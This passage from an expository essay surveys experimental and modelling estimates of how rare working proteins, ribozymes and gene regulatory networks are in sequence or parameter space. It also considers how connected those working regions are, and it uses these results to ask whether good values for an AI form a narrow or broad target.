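If only one random chain in 10²⁴ worked as an enzyme, no realistic library would contain one. Researchers therefore usually start with a working enzyme, change parts of it at random, and extrapolate from the variants that still work.

Taylor and colleagues (2001) estimated how rare working versions are of chorismate mutase, an enzyme that bacteria need to make two of their amino acids. They replaced its three helices with random sequences, but allowed only water-avoiding amino acids at the positions that face inwards. They then tested these versions in bacteria that lacked the enzyme and could grow only if given a working one. After allowing for how rarely a fully random chain has the right pattern of amino acids, they estimated that about one in 10²⁴ random chains of 93 amino acids would work. This estimate counts only enzymes built on this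 arrangement of helices, so it leaves out any other protein that could speed up the same reaction.

Much lower figures come from Douglas Axe (2004), who studied part of a beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin and similar antibiotics. The Panda's Thumb's *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007) describes the experiment. Axe expected the normal enzyme to tolerate so many changes that the test would miss the limits on a barely working one, so the experiment started from a weakened version that worked at 25 °C but not at 37 °C. Axe randomised four clusters of ten positions each, keeping the original pattern of water-avoiding and water-tolerating amino acids, and grew the bacteria on a low dose of antibiotic.

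In two clusters, about three variants in 10,000 worked. In a third, about one in 100,000 did. The fourth produced no working variants, which put its rate below about one in 50,000. Taking the tenth root of each rate and averaging gives a tolerance of about 0.38 per position, so for all 153 positions

0.38¹⁵³ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴

Among sequences that already fit the pattern, the share that work is about 10⁻⁶⁴. Only about one random sequence in 10³³ fits the pattern, so the share of all sequences that work with this particular fold is about 10⁻⁹⁷. Axe then allowed for other patterns and other folds that might do the same job, and estimated that the share may be as low as 10⁻⁷⁷. One set of experiments therefore supports three figures that span 33 orders of magnitude because they measure different shares.

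The extrapolation is very sensitive to the tolerance. If the true value were 0.5 instead of 0.38, the first figure would be 10⁻⁴⁶. The Panda's Thumb argues that the weakened enzyme had little stability to spare, so changes that a normal enzyme would survive could easily disable it. It adds that Axe's experiment could not count the enzymes with completely different structures that also break down penicillin. The step from 10⁻⁹⁷ to 10⁻⁷⁷ makes some allowance for other folds, but this is an estimate because Axe tested only one.

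Miller (2025), in *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins*, thinks that such experiments are more likely to overstate how common working proteins are. They test sequences close to a natural one, which has stability to spare, and later mutations do more damage than early ones. On a curve that Miller fits to data on the whole beta-lactamase, 19% of variants with seven changes work, and 0.6% of variants with 14 changes do. The second figure would be about 3.6% if later changes did no more damage than early ones.

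Miller then calculates that at most one sequence in 10¹⁴⁶ makes a working beta-lactamase of 263 amino acids. He counts only sequences that differ from the natural enzyme at up to about 57% of positions, because he considers working sequences beyond that boundary too sparse for a blind search to find. But the region inside the boundary is only about 10⁻⁷⁴ of the space. If one sequence in 10¹⁰⁰ worked in the rest of it, a blind search would still find none, yet the true share would be 10⁴⁶ times Miller's supposed upper limit. The calculation estimates how many relatives of one enzyme work, which is a different target from all the sequences that can do its job.

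Advocates of intelligent design cite Axe's figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ as evidence that evolution could not have found new proteins. Both Axe and Miller have worked at the Biologic Institute, which is associated with that view. The Panda's Thumb published its critique in response to such claims.

| Target | Length | Share | Count, roughly | Bits per amino acid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds ATP | 80 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁹³ | 0.5 |
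| Chorismate mutase built from three helices | 93 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁹⁷ | 0.9 |
| Beta-lactamase domain, any fold | 153 | 10⁻⁷⁷ | 10¹²² | 1.7 |
| Beta-lactamase domain, one fold | 153 | 10⁻⁹⁷ | 10¹⁰² | 2.1 |

The ATP binders have the largest share and the smallest count. Length accounts for some of the spread in shares, because a longer molecule has more positions that can be wrong, but the values in the last column are divided by length and still differ more than fourfold. The Panda's Thumb also cites an estimate of one in 10⁶³ for the lambda repressor, a protein that binds DNA. It has 92 amino acids, one fewer than the chorismate mutase, but its estimated share is 39 orders of magnitude smaller.

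The remaining differences have several causes, and nobody has run the experiments that would separate them. Miller's most useful suggestion is to distinguish loose functions, such as sticking to a molecule, from exacting ones, such as breaking a strong bond, which require particular amino acids in precise positions. According to Miller, no library of random sequences has yet produced a protein that performs an exacting function. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase* does report an enzyme from a library, but one made up of designed proteins, since fully random ones rarely fold.

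### The size of a protein family

Proteins with the same fold form a family, and statistical models can estimate a family's size without testing every member. Tian and Best (2017) based theirs on which amino acids tend to change together in natural relatives and on how stable the resulting proteins should be. Miller lists their shares for ten small proteins, and multiplying a share by 20 to the power of the length gives the count. For the WW domain, which has 35 amino acids, that is

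20³⁵ × 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ sequences

| Protein | Length | Share | Count, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW domain | 35 | 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| Villin | 35 | 10⁻³³ | 3 × 10¹² |
| IM7 | 87 | 10⁻⁸⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Titin I27 | 89 | 10⁻³⁸ | 10⁷⁸ |
| OmpA | 171 | 10⁻¹²⁶ | 10⁹⁶ |

OmpA has about 10⁷⁵ times as many sequences as the WW domain, but its share is about 10¹⁰² times smaller. IM7 and Titin I27 are almost the same length, but their shares differ by 48 orders of magnitude, so even folds of a fixed length have no typical share.

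In *An evolution-based model for designing chorismate mutase enzymes*, Russ, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the sequences such models predict work. They fitted a model to 1,259 natural relatives of the enzyme, recording which amino acids occur at each position and which pairs occur together, and used it to design new sequences. Of 1,618 designs, 481 kept bacteria growing. Of these, 46 differed from every natural sequence in the collection at 33 or more positions. Some working designs differed from the bacterium's own enzyme at up to 82% of positions, far beyond a boundary like Miller's.

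The team also made 326 sequences by choosing suitable amino acids at each position without regard to the pairs. None worked. Choices that are harmless on their own can fail in combination, which is a problem for any estimate that multiplies the tolerances of separate positions, including the versatility formula that Manrubia and Cuesta use for RNA.

The definition of working also made a large difference here. Russ and colleagues tested 1,130 of the natural sequences in *E. coli*, and only about 38% worked. Some of the rest probably catalyse a different reaction, but others may work well in their own species and not in *E. coli*. The target is therefore probably much larger if working means catalysing the reaction somewhere than if it means keeping *E. coli* growing in this experiment.

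Ben Lehner's group (2025) randomised the water-avoiding cores of small proteins and found a similar gap between folding and function. A vast number of amino acid combinations gave a stable protein, but many of these proteins no longer functioned properly because small changes in the core affected distant parts of the molecule.

For a small enough part of a protein, researchers can count the working variants directly, without a model or extrapolation. Podgornaia and Laub (2015) tested all 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions where PhoQ, a bacterial sensor, meets a partner protein it has to recognise. Of these, 1,659 worked, which is about 1%, or 6.6 bits. That is far more than the handful one might expect from looking at natural relatives. But the rest of the protein was already in place, so the figure measures only how tightly the job constrains those four positions,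 not how rare the whole protein is.

### Counting ribozymes

*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates the share of random RNA sequences that work as ribozymes (RNAs that speed up reactions) from the number of base pairs that must match and the number of letters that must be exact. For the hammerhead and some other ribozymes, the estimate is about one in 10¹² or 10¹³. A typical experiment starts with 10¹⁵ random sequences, so it should contain hundreds or thousands that work. One reason the share is so large is that extra letters can be inserted at several points without harming the ribozyme, and there can be thousands of ways to place them.

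*Could a Proto-Ribosome Emerge Spontaneously in the Prebiotic World?* compares two definitions of "working" for one RNA molecule, a possible ancestor of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells. The chance that a random RNA matches it letter for letter is 10⁻³⁶. If only the letters that seem to matter must match, the chance rises to 10⁻¹⁸, and the information needed to specify the target falls from 120 bits to 60. The paper calls the 10⁻¹⁸ estimate naive because changing a letter assumed not to matter can make the molecule fold differently.

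Longer ribozymes can be very numerous and still make up a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Lambert and colleagues (2025) used generative models, similar to the one for chorismate mutase, to design variants of a ribozyme that can assemble copies of itself from fragments. Some variants worked with as many as 65 changes, and the success rate implied that at least 10³⁹ such ribozymes exist. The molecule has about 200 letters, so that number is about 10⁻⁸⁰ of all sequences of that length. The count is a lower limit that covers only relatives of one known ribozyme, and simpler RNAs that copy themselves in other ways would add to the total.

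### Which target good values resemble

Axe's figures give three sizes for what is loosely the same target. A random chain of 153 amino acids has about one chance in 10¹⁹⁹ of being one particular molecule, one in 10⁹⁷ of working with the same fold, and one in 10⁷⁷ of doing the job with any fold. In bits, these are about 661, 322 and 256. Gyges's comparison of minds with proteins looks quite different depending on which of these three targets "good values" corresponds to.

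There is a good case for the broadest reading of what counts as working. People with very different values can live well together, and few would say that a good future requires an AI to share every detail of their own values. Similarly, bacteria don't need one particular enzyme, or even one particular fold, to survive penicillin. If many different sets of values would lead to futures people would be glad of, the exact specification in Arbital's thought experiment is the wrong target to measure, just as a letter-for-letter copy is the wrong target for the proto-ribosome.

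Good values may be a narrow target if they have to do something demanding. ATP binders are fairly common because a molecule only has to bind ATP to pass the test. An AI with great power would have to act well in many unfamiliar situations, and the chorismate mutases that failed in *E. coli* show that something can work in one setting but not in another. The 326 failed designs also resemble the failure Yudkowsky fears with values, since each part looked right on its own but the whole didn't work.

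The broad reading needs most of the details of a value system not to matter, and having many good value systems isn't enough. If a billion quite different value systems were all good, and each took 8,000 bits to specify, the share would rise by a factor of a billion, which saves only 30 bits. Leaving details free saves much more. In Axe's case, accepting any working version of the same fold instead of only the exact molecule saves about 339 bits, while also accepting other folds saves only 66 more.

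How many details matter probably depends on what people want the AI for, as Carlsmith's view of small flaws suggests. For an assistant that does limited tasks and accepts correction, the target may be larger, more like the set of molecules that bind ATP.

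## Gene regulatory networks and outcomes with many requirements

A cell in a fly's leg and a cell in its eye carry the same genes but have different ones switched on. Many genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and a group of genes that control one another in this way is called a gene regulatory network. If twenty genes must each end up in the right state, the network must meet twenty requirements at once. Researchers can use such networks to check whether an outcome with many indispensable parts must be a small target.

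### Three genes by hand

The biologist Andreas Wagner introduced a simple model of these networks in the 1990s. In its plainest form, each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a number wᵢⱼ gives the effect of gene j on gene i. The number is positive if gene j activates gene i, negative if it represses it and zero if it has no effect. At each step, every gene adds up its inputs and switches on if the sum is positive or off if it is negative:

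Sᵢ(t + 1) = sign[Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Sⱼ(t)]

The table of w's is the genotype. The phenotype is the stable pattern that the network reaches from a given start.

Suppose there are three genes, every interaction is +1 or −1, and each gene also acts on itself. Genes 1 and 2 start on, gene 3 starts off, and the target is the state with all three on. In the network below, gene 2 represses itself and the other eight interactions are activating.

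| Step | Genes 1, 2, 3 | Sum for gene 1 | Sum for gene 2 | Sum for gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on, on, off | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 1 | on, off, on | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 | on, on, on | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

At step 2 every sum is positive, so the pattern stays as it is. If gene 3 repressed gene 1 instead of activating it, the network would cycle through six patterns forever. Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012), in *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling*, found that random networks in every version of the model cycle more often than they settle.

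There are 2⁹ = 512 networks of this kind, few enough to check them all. The target is stable in 64 of them, but only 12, or 2.3% of the 512, reach it from this start. If each mutation flips one sign, ten of the 12 form a single connected set. The other two are isolated, so any mutation stops them from reaching the target. The network in which every interaction is activating still reaches the target after any one of five of its nine possible mutations.

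### Twenty genes

Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, studied larger networks, in which some interactions can be absent. With four genes, fewer than 0.5% of networks reached the target. With 20 genes and 200 interactions, about five in a billion did, which is 27.5 bits. Twenty genes have 2²⁰ possible patterns, so a random network has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of holding any particular one. The share that reached the target is about 190 times smaller because a network must also reach the pattern from the given start.

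The count is still enormous. There are about 10¹⁷⁹ ways to choose 200 interactions and their signs, so about 10¹⁷¹ networks work.

These networks are also well connected. Ciliberti and colleagues found 37,338 working networks with five genes and six or seven interactions, and a random walk that changed one interaction at a time visited all of them. With 12 genes, 99.8% of the working networks were in one component. The exceptions were mainly small networks with one or two interactions per gene, some of which had no working neighbours.

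Working networks are far from randomly scattered. Maynard Smith's condition fN > 1 requires a working network to have, on average, more than one working neighbour. A 20-gene network has at most 800 neighbours, so if working networks were scattered at random, a network would have about 0.000004 working neighbours. In one sample of 20-gene networks, the fraction of neighbours that worked ranged from 0.3% to 98%. A network tends to be robust when its sums are far from zero, because one changed interaction then can't reverse a sign, and when it reaches the target in few steps.

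Another study by the same team in 2007 found, according to Whitacre and Bender (2009) in *Degeneracy*, that networks with the same pattern can differ from one another almost as much as random networks do, and that a huge variety of other patterns lies one mutation away. A large neutral network doesn't guarantee that variety, however. In Whitacre and Bender's own simulations, systems with identical spare parts had access to far fewer new phenotypes than systems whose parts only partly overlapped in function, and the size of the neutral network did not explain the difference.

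The networks that meet all twenty requirements are a tiny share of the possible networks, but there are a vast number of them, and almost all belong to one connected region. The model is crude because real genes are not simply on or off and real interactions vary in strength.

### Stripes on a fly embryo

When interactions can take any strength, a target can be connected and still occupy a zero share of parameter space. *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character* (2021) maps the two-gene networks that settle at expression levels of exactly 0.3 and 0.6, which form one connected region. Two genes have four interactions, and requiring two exact levels leaves only two of them free to vary independently. The region is therefore a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space and has no volume. It gains volume only if levels close to 0.3 and 0.6 also count.

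The best-known calculation with continuous quantities concerns the fruit fly embryo. Thin stripes of active genes mark the boundaries between its segments. One row of cells has the gene *wingless* switched on, the row behind it has *engrailed* on, and the pattern repeats every four rows. In 2000, George von Dassow, Eli Meir, Edwin Munro and Garrett Odell modelled the genes that maintain these stripes, using equations for how fast cells make, break down and exchange the genes' products. The equations contain about 48 numbers that nobody had measured, many of which could plausibly vary by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The team drew them all at random, and about one set of values in 200 produced the right stable stripes.

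If the 48 parameters were independent and equally tolerant, the fraction t of its range that each could occupy would satisfy

t⁴⁸ = 1/200, so t ≈ 0.90

A random value for any one parameter would therefore be acceptable about 90% of the time. But with the same tolerance and 1,000 parameters, the share would be

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶

or about 152 bits. High tolerance for each parameter is therefore compatible with a hopelessly small share. To keep the share at one in 200 with 1,000 parameters, each would have to tolerate about 99.5% of its range.

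The 90% is only an average, and very different situations can produce it. The share would also be roughly one in 200 if forty parameters didn't matter at all and eight each worked over about half their range. Adding another 952 parameters that don't matter would then leave the share unchanged. The share falls as the number of constraints grows, and there may be far fewer constraints than parameters.

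The fly model seems closer to this second case. Ingolia (2004), in *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network*, traced its success to two feedback loops, in which a gene's activity helps to keep that gene active. Such a loop can act as a switch that stays on or off after the signal that set it has gone. The stripes then form as long as each cell keeps the state it started in. Ingolia derived four inequalities that the parameters must satisfy for both switches to work. About 8.2% of random settings met all four, and these included more than 90% of the settings that produced the stripes.

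Most settings that met the four conditions still failed, because the starting pattern lacked some of the genes' products and the cells' gene expression went wrong early. When Ingolia used a more realistic starting pattern, 41% of the settings that met the conditions succeeded, up from 6.8%.

The wiring mattered more than any of these numbers. With only the interactions that experiments had established, von Dassow's team found no working settings. They got the one-in-200 figure after adding two interactions that created the feedback loops. But wiring alone doesn't determine what a circuit does. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* reports that, among nearly 17 million three-gene circuits, each of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 functions, depending on how the genes combined their inputs.

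How much an added requirement shrinks the target can depend on the network's wiring. As the embryo grows and its cells divide, for example, each stripe has to stay one cell wide. Ingolia found no setting of the original model that managed this, because both daughters of a *wingless* cell kept the gene on. Ingolia then rewired the model to fit newer experiments. In the new version, 9.6% of random settings formed the stripes and 1.7% also kept them narrow after division, so the extra requirement shrank the target by 2.5 bits.

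Robustness also depends on the shape of the working region, not just its volume. A square with sides of 1 and a strip 100 long and 0.01 wide have the same area, but a random step of 0.1 will usually leave the strip and rarely leave the square. In *Shape, Size, and Robustness*, Dayarian, Chaves and colleagues (2009) followed random walks through the fly model's parameters and found that the working region is much narrower in some directions than in others, and that most failures happened in the narrow directions.

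Forming the right stripes is also a fairly loose standard. *Inferring Drosophila gap gene regulatory network* analyses 101 models of a related set of fly genes, all fitted to detailed measurements of where and when each gene is active. Some parameters, such as those unrelated to regulation, varied widely across the models, but most of the parameters that describe how one gene regulates another stayed within a narrow range.

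### Circuits with several jobs

The requirements for a single pattern may be unusually easy to meet together. Real networks often have several functions. For example, the genes that mark a fly's segments also help to build its wings.

Martin and Wagner (2008), in *Multifunctionality and Robustness Trade-Offs in Model Genetic Circuits*, required networks in Wagner's model to reach one target from one starting state and a second target from another. With six genes there are 8.6 × 10¹³ networks. About 5.9 × 10¹⁰ of them, or 1 in 1,500 (10.5 bits), could meet one requirement, but only about 2 × 10⁷, or 1 in 4 million (22 bits), could meet both. If the two requirements had been independent, about 4 × 10⁷ networks would have met both. The second requirement was therefore slightly more restrictive than the first.

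Robustness followed the same pattern. In a sample of 12-gene networks that could do both jobs, the median network could still do a given one of the jobs after about half of all mutations, and both after about a quarter. But networks robust in one job were not fragile in the other, and most working networks usually still lay in one large component.

In *Constraint and Contingency in Multifunctional Gene Regulatory Circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2013) examined every possible circuit of three genes in a different model. Each gene has a table giving its next state for each of the eight on-off combinations of the three genes. Three tables of eight entries make a genotype of 24 binary digits, so there are 2²⁴ circuits, or about 16.8 million. A function pairs a particular starting state with the stable pattern it leads to.

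The easiest function is to start in a pattern and stay there, which fixes one entry in each gene's table and so costs 3 bits. Each further function of this kind fixes another three entries:

| Functions required | Circuits in the largest neutral set | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,097,152 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 1/64 | 6 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 1/512 | 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/16,777,216 | 24 |

Payne and Wagner found that, for functions in general, multiplying the shares for each function gave a reasonable estimate of the share for all of them together, though the estimate became less accurate as the number of functions grew.

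Circuits with any one function always formed a single connected network. When several functions were required, some sets of circuits split into more than 20 pieces, and as few as 16% of sets stayed in one piece. The order in which a circuit acquired its functions could then matter, because an early change could leave it in a piece that contained no circuit with the next function. Circuits with more functions were also less robust.

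These circuits have only three genes, which leaves few alternatives. Ciliberti and colleagues report that, in Wagner's model, circuits with several functions are more often disconnected than circuits with one, but that a single giant component still dominates as the number of genes grows. Payne and Wagner also expect larger circuits to have far more genotypes for a given set of functions. The number of suitable genotypes would then rise, but their share of all genotypes would still shrink with each added function.

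The number of circuits that qualify also depends heavily on whether the functions are specified in advance, as with Rogero's shuffled deck of cards. The number of circuits with at least two functions of any kind was only 34% lower than the number with at least one.

### Complex bodies

A body has many more parts than a pattern of active genes. *On the evolution and development of morphological complexity* (Hagolani, Zimm and colleagues, 2021) simulated growing embryos, including how their cells divide, move, stick together and signal to one another. Every embryo began as a small flat sheet of cells. The team wired genes and cell behaviours together at random and measured each resulting form's complexity by how hard it was to predict a cell's position from those of its neighbours.

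Complex forms were much rarer than simple ones, which is consistent with the simplicity-bias bound. The team also took networks that produced forms of varying complexity and altered one parameter at a time, up to 200 times, keeping each change that left the form nearly the same. They could keep fewer changes when the form was more complex. Most networks that made complex forms had at least one mutation that turned the embryo back into a flat sheet, but hardly any simple form was a single mutation away from a complex one. Different networks often produced similar simple forms but very rarely similar complex ones.

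Hagolani and colleagues attribute this to how embryos build complicated shapes. Cells in different places have to behave differently, so the embryo needs separate territories in which different genes are active. Each territory needs its own interactions, with strengths in the right range, and a mutation can disrupt any of these.

This is probably the strongest evidence in biology that a complicated outcome with many requirements takes up little of parameter space, but it has some weaknesses. The measure gives high scores to a randomly crumpled sheet, and few of the complex forms looked like animals. The simulations had at most 10 genes and 5,000 cells, and the forms were simpler than those of most real animals. The networks were also random, while evolution may have favoured robust designs in real ones. Even in these random networks, many parameters could vary without visibly changing the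 form, although removing the interactions they describe would have ruined it.

### Stripes in bacteria

All of these results come from computer models. But Santos-Moreno, Tasiudi and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness and innovation in synthetic genotype networks*, built more than twenty small regulatory networks in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each network had three parts that could repress one another, and each part made a protein that glowed a different colour. The first network glowed green only at intermediate concentrations of a sugar, so it would form a green stripe along a gradient from low to high concentration.

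The team then changed one interaction at a time, altering its strength, adding it or removing it. Several quite different networks still made the green stripe, and a chain of working intermediates joined them. Adding one interaction turned the green stripe blue, and the blue-stripe networks also formed a connected set. Another single change led to a chain of networks whose colours rose and fell over time. In one case, a network kept its stripe throughout if the team added an interaction and then strengthened another, but lost it between the two changes if they reversed the order.

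Twenty networks are too few to estimate what share of networks produces each phenotype, so the team fitted a mathematical model to some of the measurements and checked it against others. The model covered all 1,873,152 networks that could be built from their parts. About 10% made a green stripe, 10% a blue one, and 80% neither. The green-stripe networks formed a single connected piece, and so did the blue-stripe ones. In random walks through the model, networks with a stripe typically changed phenotype after two mutations, compared with 12 for networks without one.

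The experiment shows directly that working regulatory networks can form connected chains in living cells. It is weaker evidence about the size of the target. The 10% figure depends on a small set of parts that the team already knew to work in bacteria, and on counting even lopsided stripes as stripes. Some of the "single" mutations also changed up to 20 letters of DNA, which would rarely happen in one step in nature.

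### Whether the parts of value are separate requirements

If each indispensable part of human values is a separate requirement on an AI's weights, the share of settings that meet all the requirements is the product of the shares that meet each one. Good values then take up almost none of the space, even if each part is easy to get. With a hundred requirements, each met by half of all settings, only one setting in 2^100 would meet them all, which is a reduction of 100 bits. The results on circuits with several jobs support this way of counting, since each new job reduced the share of suitable circuits by about the same factor as the one before.

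Requirements that share a cause can be far from independent. In the fly model, the right genes have to be on in the right rows and off in all the others, but two switches and a suitable starting pattern meet nearly all of these requirements. If one setting in 1,000 contained a mechanism that met all hundred requirements, at least one setting in 1,000 would meet them all, which amounts to at most about 10 bits instead of 100. In an AI, a disposition to find out what people want and to take it seriously might similarly lead to honesty, respect for people's freedom and noticing when they are bored. These values could share a cause without reducing to one another, just as the rows of a fly's segment differ even though the same switches maintain them.

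Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the requirements are related, and biology has examples of both related and unrelated requirements. Martin and Wagner paired their targets at random, so there was no reason for one mechanism to serve both. The fly's stripes, by contrast, are parts of one organised pattern. Human values look more like the stripes in some ways, because the same people hold them and apply them to the same lives. But Yudkowsky uses examples of minds that lack only boredom or only consciousness to argue that a mind can have some human values without others, and an AI need not have the mechanism that links them in people.

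Shared causes don't always help, either. Requirements can conflict, and then the share of parameter settings that meet all of them is smaller than the product of their separate shares. The original fly model, for example, could form the stripes but could not keep them narrow when cells divided. Many requirements can also fail together when a mechanism they share fails. In Ingolia's tests, the typical setting that failed to make the stripes broke three of the four conditions.

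## Whether the regions are connected and can be reached

How easily a search that moves in small steps finds its target depends on the target's layout as well as its size. The simplest baseline for judging real maps is a map that assigns each genotype a phenotype at random.

### What chance alone would connect

Reidys, Stadler and Schuster modelled neutral networks as random graphs in *Generic Properties of Combinatory Maps*. They found that a network extends through sequence space once the fraction of neighbours that share its phenotype passes a threshold.

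There are in fact two thresholds. A sequence of length L with κ possible letters at each position has (κ − 1)L neighbours. Large connected pieces appear when, on average, more than one of these neighbours has the same phenotype, which is Maynard Smith's condition fN > 1. At a second, much higher threshold, nearly the whole set joins into one piece:

λ = 1 − κ^(−1/(κ−1))

This is the point at which isolated genotypes disappear. Suppose each neighbour belongs to the set with probability λ. A genotype is isolated if none of its neighbours belongs, which has probability (1 − λ)^((κ−1)L). The set has λκᴸ genotypes, so the expected number of isolated ones is

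λ [κ(1 − λ)^(κ−1)]ᴸ

As sequences get longer, the number of isolated sequences grows without limit if the bracket is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Setting the bracket equal to 1 gives the threshold for λ, which is 0.5 for binary strings, 0.37 for RNA and 0.15 for proteins. In RNA of length 100, a λ of 0.3 would leave about 2 × 10¹³ isolated sequences, while a λ of 0.4 would almost certainly leave none.

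On a random map, the fraction of neighbours that share a phenotype equals the phenotype's share of the space. An RNA structure would therefore have to cover more than a third of all sequences to form one connected network. At length 12, only the unfolded chain is that common. If real maps were random, nearly every phenotype would consist of isolated points, and any search by small steps would almost certainly fail to find a phenotype with a small share.

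### Why real maps are not random

Greenbury and colleagues compared models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein clusters with scrambled versions. Scrambling kept the number of genotypes for each phenotype but moved them to random places. In RNA of length 55, the average structure has a share of about 10⁻¹³, and each sequence has 165 neighbours. On a scrambled map, a sequence would have on average

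165 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

neighbours with the same structure. On the real map, the average robustness is about 0.14, which gives 23. Neighbours share a structure about a trillion times more often than chance would produce, and this takes RNA far past the first threshold, which is 0.006 at this length.

Maynard Smith's word game works for the same reason. Greenbury and colleagues used a Scrabble dictionary with 4,175 four-letter words, 0.9% of all four-letter strings. If the words were scattered at random, each would have about 0.9 neighbours that are also words, but the real average is 11. English words follow patterns. For example, the second letter is a vowel 74% of the time. A word that fits the pattern usually still fits after one letter changes.

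Across all three models, robustness rises roughly in line with the logarithm of a phenotype's share, because share is a product over positions and robustness is an average over them. Arbital's editors, for example, imagined a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. If 500 of its bytes can vary freely, fixing 100 of those makes the share about 10²⁴¹ times smaller but lowers the robustness only from 0.5 to 0.4. A target can therefore become extremely small while staying fairly robust.

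Sequences are less likely to share a structure the more mutations separate them. In RNA of length 12, a sequence seven mutations away from another is slightly less likely than a random sequence to have the same structure.

### How a large set breaks into pieces

The genotypes that produce a robust phenotype can still form many disconnected groups. In RNA, every base pair combines A or G with C or U. Changing one letter at a time, GC can become AU through GU, which also pairs. But GC can't become CG without losing the pairing, because the intermediate would be CC or GG, and neither pairs.

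Schaper, Johnston and Louis (2011), in *Epistasis can lead to fragmented neutral spaces and contingency in evolution*, point out that the six possible base pairs fall into two groups of three, and that single mutations can't turn a pair from one group into a pair from the other without breaking the pairing. The set of sequences that can form a structure with n pairs should therefore split into about 2ⁿ pieces or more. The twelve-letter hairpin has three pairs, so the 884,736 sequences that can form it fall into eight separate sets of 110,592.

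Schaper and colleagues tested connectivity by enumerating every sequence of length 15. The sets of sequences for the 431 structures split into 12,526 pieces, an average of 29 per structure, and only 19 sets were in one piece. The largest pieces of a set were usually similar in size, so no single one dominated. Base pairs were the main cause of the splitting. When the team also allowed both letters of a pair to change at once, most of the large sets gained a dominant piece, as random-graph theory predicts.

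Base-pairing rules are not the only cause of disconnection. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen examined a structure of 18 letters with six pairs, whose compatible sequences fall into 2⁶ = 64 separate sets. Within one of these sets, the sequences that actually folded into the structure formed two separate pieces, of 51,028 and 5,169 sequences.

A neutral set can split into many pieces that are each still very large. A structure of length 100 with 30 pairs would have about a billion pieces. If its neutral set had the average size for that length, 5 × 10³⁴ sequences, each piece would hold about 5 × 10²⁵ sequences, far more than any population could explore.

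A population confined to one piece of a neutral set loses access to the other pieces and to the phenotypes that border only those pieces. At length 15, a single piece bordered on average only 42% of the structures that the whole set bordered, and on average only 14% of those structures bordered every piece. Two populations with the same phenotype can therefore have access to different new phenotypes, depending on which piece each is in. The 42% average rises to 76% for the large pieces of common structures, so confinement restricts access most for small pieces and rare structures.

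The working genotypes of a gene network can also be split into separate pieces. Schaper and colleagues describe a study by Boldhaus and Klemm of a simple on-off model of the network that controls cell division in yeast. The working genotypes formed nearly half a billion pieces, each with at least 6 × 10²⁴ genotypes, and the natural network was in one of the smaller pieces. This result depends on an artificial rule for what counts as a single mutation. In the networks that Ciliberti and colleagues studied, almost all the working genotypes were in one piece. A huge target can evidently be either fragmented or mostly connected, and the number of genotypes in it isn't enough to tell which.

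The genetic code contains a small example of a disconnected neutral network. Six three-letter codes specify the amino acid serine: AGU, AGC, UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG. A series of single-letter mutations cannot lead from the first two to the other four without passing through a code for a different amino acid. For every other amino acid, single-letter mutations connect all the codes.

A large or quickly mutating population can sometimes cross a gap of two mutations, because the second mutation can repair the damage before selection removes the first. Schaper and colleagues cite evidence that some mitochondrial RNAs have switched from GC to AU pairs through intermediates that work badly. Switches from GC to CG were very rare.

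### Whether uphill paths exist

It matters less that a phenotype is split into separate pieces if a search can pass through other phenotypes on the way. With hundreds of dimensions, there may be a way around the valleys between peaks. The traditional worry that a search will climb a low peak and get stuck comes from landscapes with two dimensions, where a valley surrounds every peak. The review of fitness landscapes by Srivastava and colleagues describes an extreme theoretical case, in which a landscape can have a single peak even though almost any two positions, considered alone, appear to give two peaks with a valley between them.

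Neutral networks provide many of these detours. In *New structural variation in evolutionary searches of RNA neutral networks*, Sumedha, Martin and Wagner followed RNA sequences as they drifted without changing structure. After a moderate number of mutations, more than 80% of the structures one mutation away had not been one mutation away from the starting sequence. Searching every nearby sequence instead would take far too long, even with shape-space covering. Sumedha and colleagues calculate that a billion bacteria would need about 4 × 10²⁵ years to try most of the 100-letter sequences within 20 mutations of a starting point.

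Researchers measure navigability by giving every phenotype a random fitness and looking for a path to the fittest phenotype along which fitness never falls. In simulations of short RNAs, protein clusters and compact proteins on a grid, such a path existed more than 60% of the time. For grid proteins that could take non-compact shapes too, it existed at most 1.3% of the time. Scrambling the map for compact proteins on a 3 × 3 × 3 grid cut the figure from 67% to zero, so the resemblance between neighbours is sometimes essential for navigability.

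Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out which features of a map produce peaks. A neutral component is a peak if its phenotype is fitter than every phenotype it borders. If it borders ε others and fitness is random, each of the ε + 1 phenotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so

P(peak) = 1/(ε + 1)

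Adding this up over all components gives the expected number of peaks. The three-switch lamp has one dark component and one bright one, each bordering one other phenotype, and three dim components that each border two. The expected number is

1/2 + 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 = 2

Listing all six rankings of dark, dim and bright confirms this. There are three peaks if dim is fittest, two if it is least fit and one if it is in the middle.

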